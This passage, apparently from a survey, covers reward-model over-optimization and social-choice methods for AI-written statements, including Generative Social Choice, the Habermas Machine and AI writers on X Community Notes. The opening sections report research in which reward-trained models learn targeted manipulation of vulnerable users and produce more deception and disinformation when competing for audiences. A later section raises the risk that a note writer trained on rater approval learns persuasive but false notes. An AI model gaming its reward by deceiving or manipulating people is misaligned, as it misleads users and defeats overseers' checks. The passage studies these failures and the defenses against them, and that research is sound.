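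Such a small group is enough because the formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately, regardless of how many similar prompts there are. If manipulation would put off most users but the prompt reveals who is vulnerable, training can raise approval among the 2 percent without losing any from the rest. A policy that couldn't tell users apart would have to weigh the two groups against each other. A check of average behavior could easily miss the problem, because 98 percent of conversations would look normal. Williams and colleagues found that further safety training and filtering by other models helped in some settings, but in others led to subtler manipulation.

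Competition for an audience can have similar effects, even on models instructed to remain truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose between competing messages, and the models then trained on the winning ones.

| Setting | Gain | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
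| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

These are all relative changes, so the large rise in social media disinformation doesn't mean that most posts were false. Language models also played the audience, and real people might be harder or easier to fool. But the results fit the basic theory. If voters can't check a claim, a false one can win as easily as a true one, and a writer who can invent claims has more to choose from.

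### Defenses and what they cost

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move toward answers that the reward model overrates. In the three-answer example, a penalty of τ = 0.1 gave a better result than either the starting policy or weaker penalties, but choosing that value requires an independent measure of quality. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so it worked much like stopping training early. The penalty also holds back good answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

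New comparisons address errors about unusual answers more directly. By the time the worst of the three answers makes up 86 percent of the samples, annotators will have seen it often enough to correct its score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Wolf and colleagues showing that retraining on updated feedback slows over-optimization, although the gains shrink with each round. New comparisons cost money and change the slate, which has the effects described in earlier sections. They also don't correct sycophancy if the same people keep voting for answers that agree with them.

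An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Averaging five models with independent errors would raise the true quality of the highest-scoring of 100 answers from about 1.8 to 2.3. If the five models share half of the error variance, it would rise only to 2.0. Other ways of combining scores handle a badly wrong model differently.

| Scores from five models | Mean | Median | Minimum |
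|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 50 | 10.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 50, 50, 50 | 30.4 | 50 | 1 |
| −5, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.4 | 3 | −5 |

When five models score an answer, one inflated score can distort the mean. The median resists two inflated scores but not three. The minimum resists four, but a low score from any one model can rule out a good answer. If the models represent different groups of people, choosing among the mean, median and minimum means choosing a voting rule, and the minimum gives each group a veto.

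*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found that scoring each answer by the ensemble's lowest reward, or by the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, nearly eliminated over-optimization when choosing the best of n answers. In reinforcement learning, this also required a small KL penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimization without eliminating it, because all the models sometimes made the same mistakes. For example, if all the models learned from annotators who like flattery, they will probably all overrate it.

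Pessimism means scoring an answer by a cautious estimate, such as its estimated score minus the uncertainty. If a familiar answer scores 2 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and a novel one scores 3 with an uncertainty of 1.5, the familiar answer wins by 1.8 to 1.5. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that pessimism can succeed where the plain estimate fails, provided the data cover the right answers well enough. However, pessimism is biased against new ideas, including compromises a generator might invent that would benefit everyone.

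Developers can also optimize less. Choosing the best of n answers makes any kind of answer at most n times as common, so a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 will affect at most one in 100 after best-of-100 selection. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes choosing at random from a top fraction of answers. Choosing from the top 10 percent makes any fault at most ten times as common. In the example with normal errors, this gives an average quality of 1.24. Choosing the best of ten has the same tenfold limit but gives only 1.09, while choosing the best of 100 gives 1.77 with a hundredfold limit.

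These limits help against rare faults but not common ones. If a tenth of the starting policy's answers already agree with a user's mistake, a limit that permits a tenfold increase would allow every answer to agree with it.

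## Guarantees over every possible option: voting on machine-written statements

Some systems use a model to search for new options, because the statement that best represents a group may be one that no member has written. Voters then need protection against a poor search as well as a poor voting rule. The rules in earlier sections compare only the candidates on the slate, so they can't be used to tell whether a better one is missing.

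*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a guarantee that covers every statement anyone could write. The method publishes several statements and guarantees that no large group with a shared view will go entirely unrepresented. It uses several because, for any single statement, there is nearly always another that a majority would prefer.

### Two queries and a guarantee

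The participants first describe their opinions in their own words. The method then assumes that a model can answer two kinds of query.

- A discriminative query, Disc(i, α), predicts how highly person i would rate statement α.
- A generative query, Gen(S, r), writes the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group S is as high as possible. If r is the size of the group, this is the statement that its least satisfied member likes best.

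Suppose k statements will represent n people, with each statement representing n/k of them. The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, is that there is no group of at least n/k people who all rate the same statement at θ or higher but are each represented by a statement they rate below θ. That shared statement can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has thought of.

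The algorithm builds the slate one statement at a time.

1. Use Gen to find the statement whose (n/k)-th highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible, and add it to the slate.
2. Use Disc to find the n/k people who rate it highest. The statement represents them, and they leave.
3. Repeat with everyone else until the slate has k statements.

For example, suppose six people are discussing an empty lot, and the slate has room for two statements. The table shows how they would rate three statements from 0 to 6. Participants proposed only the first two.

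| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make it a park | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sell it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Build homes above a clinic | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The third-highest rating is 5 for the park, 2 for selling and 4 for the homes. The park therefore goes on the slate and represents persons 1, 2 and 3. Among the other three people, the lowest rating is 0 for the park, 2 for selling and 4 for the homes, so the algorithm adds the homes. A slate of the two original proposals would have broken the guarantee, because persons 4, 5 and 6 all rate the homes at 4 or higher and both original proposals at 3 or lower.

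The proof is by contradiction. If a group were neglected, one of its members would have been the first to leave. The whole group was still present at the start of that round, so Gen could have returned the statement they all rate at θ or higher. The statement it returned must have done at least as well, so everyone who left in that round rates their statement at θ or higher, including that first member, who therefore wasn't neglected.

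A group's complaint fails if even one member is satisfied. If person 5 had rated selling at 6, the slate of two original proposals would have been acceptable, however little persons 4 and 6 liked it. Fish and colleagues considered a stronger condition, under which a group could object whenever all its members preferred some other statement to their own, but showed that it cannot always be satisfied.

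The model also has to read enough people's opinions at once. With 100 participants and five statements, no algorithm can guarantee representation if each generative query covers at most 16 people. Within any small group, a niche statement may do as well as one with broad support, so the model might never return the popular one. Fish and colleagues think real opinions are too structured for this to happen often. If there is a limit on how freely statements can single out arbitrary sets of people, random samples are enough, and the required sample size doesn't depend on the total number of participants.

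### Five statements about abortion

Fish and colleagues tested the method in August 2024 with 100 US residents, who wrote about abortion and rated five example statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the queries, and its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, its predictions ranked them correctly 87 percent of the time. GPT-4o was worse at finding people who might agree with one another, so the researchers used a clustering method for that and had GPT-4o write a statement for each cluster.

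A new sample of 100 people rated the resulting slate. The researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

Much of this success came from GPT-4o and the matching, because a slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt scored 78 on the same measure. The algorithm did better on proportionality. The researchers looked for groups that could object to one slate by pointing to a statement on the other. The largest such group had five people for the algorithm's slate and nine for the single-prompt slate. A violation needs 20, so neither slate failed, but each faced only five rival statements.

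### When the answers are inexact

In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out how much of the guarantee still holds when the model makes mistakes. Their theorem uses four measures of error. They also limit the slate's total length in words, so a longer statement has to represent more people.

- β is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- γ is the smallest share of the best statement's support that the model's own statement achieves.
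- δ is how many rating points lower that support may be.
- μ is the fraction of the allowed length within which the model effectively searches.

A neglected group can then be up to 1/(γμ) times as large as before, and its members may rate their own statements up to 2β + δ points below θ. The prediction error β counts twice because the model may underrate a good statement and overrate the one it chooses. If β is 1, γ is 0.8 and the other two errors are absent, a group that needed 20 members now needs 25, and its members may rate their statements two points below θ.

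No algorithm can improve on 2β + δ in general. The result is demanding because β is the largest error, not the average. On a scale from 0 to 6, a single prediction that is off by three points makes 2β equal to the full range of the scale, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

In practice, the method did much better than the worst case. Boehmer and colleagues applied it to three sets of drug reviews and one set of suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with 41 to 80 people in each. They checked 100 statements from each run to see whether any large group would have a complaint. Between 5 and 19 percent of the statements revealed one, compared with 13 to 68 percent for four simpler methods. But the check used GPT-4o in place of the participants, so it could miss a view that the model consistently misinterprets.

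### The Habermas Machine

Groups often want one statement that everyone can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Google DeepMind to write such statements, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants, usually in groups of five, wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

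A language model drafts 16 group statements from these opinions. A second model, the personalized reward model, predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to pick one winner. The system does this four times. The participants then rank the four winners, and the Schulze method picks one statement from their actual rankings. Participants criticize that statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms to produce a revised one.

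More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. In 75 groups, participants compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

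Group members also moved closer together. The gap between the majority's and minority's shares of the group grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Reading one another's opinions alone had no such effect.

Tessler and colleagues estimated the minority's influence by comparing numerical representations of the texts. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. Their weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after the criticisms. Participants preferred the revised statements about two-thirds of the time, so the extra weight did not reduce general approval.

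Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. It also describes a common complaint that endorsement is not enough and that people should be able to trace and contest how a system has represented them.

### What a clone-independent rule protects

Tessler and colleagues chose a clone-independent rule so that very similar drafts would not split the vote. This is a sensible precaution when one model writes all 16 drafts.

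But the rule works from predicted rankings, and small errors in those rankings can place another statement between two paraphrases, so that they no longer count as clones. The reward model may also rate two drafts as equivalent when they differ in a way that matters to one member, such as a dropped exemption.

The rule also offers no protection against a missing draft. Both models are versions of the same language model, Chinchilla, so they may have the same blind spots. If the writer leaves out an unfamiliar argument, the predictor may not predict that anyone will miss it. Participants vote only on drafts that have already won a predicted vote. Their best protection is the round of criticism, when they can raise the missing argument.

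Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that clone independence can work against common ground. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the Schulze method elects it, because it treats the 99 neutral statements as one.

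They propose choosing from the "proportional veto core", which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A fraction t of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer a set of other statements that makes up more than 1 − t + ε of the generator's output. A smaller tolerance ε makes blocking easier. If ε is zero, slightly more than 1 percent of voters could block the insult, because they prefer the other 99 percent of the model's output.

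Their algorithm draws many statements, then asks randomly chosen voters, one after another, to strike out their least favorite of the remaining ones. The last statement left wins. With the 100 statements above, 99 voters get a turn. Even if only 10 percent of the population likes the insult least, the chance that none of them gets a turn is about 3 in 100,000.

This also helps answer whether 16 drafts are enough. With ε at 0.1, the core always contains at least a tenth of the generator's output, so 16 independent drafts include a member of it at least 81 percent of the time. Recognizing that member is harder, and the proof requires about 10,800 drafts to do it with 95 percent confidence for any population. Most cases probably require far fewer, but Chooi and colleagues prove that the number any method needs to recognize a member must grow with 1/ε², while the number needed just to include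 one grows with 1/ε.

In tests with preferences simulated by ChatGPT, Schulze and plurality sometimes chose statements far outside the core. Compromise statements written by a language model usually did well, but did significantly worse when the model was not properly adapted to the population.

### Community Notes

The largest public test of machine-written options is on X, formerly Twitter. In its Community Notes program, volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the rule. It predicts rater u's rating of note n as

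r(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful and i(u) is how generous the rater is. The last term measures how well the note's slant matches the rater's viewpoint, which the system infers from past ratings. What remains, i(n), is the note's score.

Suppose the first two terms are zero, and 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 while 10 have a viewpoint of −1. If all 90 like a note and the other 10 don't, the formula fits their ratings with a slant of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. A note that 80 percent of each group likes has a slant of zero and a score of 0.8. The second note scores higher, even though 80 raters like it and 90 like the first.

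Li and colleagues proposed letting AI systems write notes while only people rate them. They also suggested training the AI systems on these ratings. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would respond to a note and calculate its likely score, which would serve as the reward. They warned that the AI systems could learn to produce persuasive but false notes, or converge on one bland, inoffensive style. The volume of notes could also overwhelm raters, and human writers might lose interest.

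X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, X's own team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's Community Writer wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52 percent of those rated helpful. The team also reports that the daily number of helpful notes from all writers rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026.

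The Community Writer uses a model trained on what raters previously found helpful. Other models predict which drafts will succeed and reject the rest. Another deletes published proposals that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This has limited the burden on raters, since the system's notes used only 22 percent of all ratings. But it also means that many notes are rejected on a prediction before raters can decide. The system drafted notes for 76,787 posts from its largest supply and submitted notes for 8,981 of them.

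The effect on human writers is less clear. People proposed no note on 42 percent of the posts that had a helpful one. Miller and colleagues think this is because people saw the AI's note and were satisfied. It could also mean that people have stopped trying, especially since the Community Writer was first on 60 percent of the posts where it and someone else both proposed a note. If the Community Writer's share of helpful notes was still 52 percent in September, all other writers combined produced about 11 percent fewer helpful notes than a year earlier.

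Whether AI or human notes rate better depends on the measure. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study covering September 2025 to March 2026, found that among notes that received a verdict, raters judged 88.8 percent of AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5 percent of human ones. This measure excludes the many notes that never get a verdict. In Li and Bakker's (2026) field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 13 percent of the AI writer's notes were rated helpful, compared with 18 percent of human notes. The AI posted later, so its notes received fewer ratings. But only 1 percent of its notes were rated unhelpful, compared with 4 percent of human ones, so it would have scored higher than the human writers on R Street's measure.

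These figures don't measure whether the notes are true. X trains the writer to win raters' approval and also uses that approval to measure success, so the data can't rule out the persuasive but false notes that Li and colleagues feared.

### If the generator misses the best statement

All these systems depend on a model finding good options, and the theorems show how much is lost when it doesn't. In the theorem of Boehmer and colleagues, γ has to hold for every possible group. If a model can't express one group's view, γ is close to zero and the guarantee is worthless, even if the model writes excellent statements for nearly everyone else.

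Nobody can measure γ directly, because that would require knowing the best possible statement. Fish and colleagues instead compared GPT-4o with people. For random groups of four, they scored each statement by the lowest rating any member was predicted to give it. GPT-4o's statement beat all four members' own statements 61 percent of the time, while a statement no better than theirs would win 20 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the model can find compromises, but GPT-4o also predicted the ratings, so some of these wins may reflect its prediction errors.

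The veto core depends on the generator in a different way. If the model wrote the insult 99 percent of the time and a neutral statement only 1 percent, more than 99 percent of voters would have to object to block the insult. Copies of a statement again affect the outcome, which clone independence had prevented, so whoever chooses the model has a form of agenda power. Chooi and colleagues say that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to voters. In their experiments, they had the model write from the perspectives of randomly drawn voters, which ties the frequency of each view more closely to the population.

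The search for notes is already narrow on X. The largest set of posts open to AI writers included only 73 percent of those on which a person wrote a helpful note. Mantzarlis (2026), writing in Indicator, reports that eight bots were producing half of all helpful notes, in languages and on topics that reflected how their operators had set them up. Raters can only judge the notes that get written. Human writers still fill some of these gaps. In June, 30 percent of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

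Fish and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for important decisions. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the machine's slate, and would adopt the slate only if none of their own statements revealed a neglected group. This would show when the model had ignored a view someone had expressed, but not when both the model and the participants had missed a compromise. In the example of the empty lot, a slate of the park and the sale would pass, because nobody had proposed building homes above a clinic.
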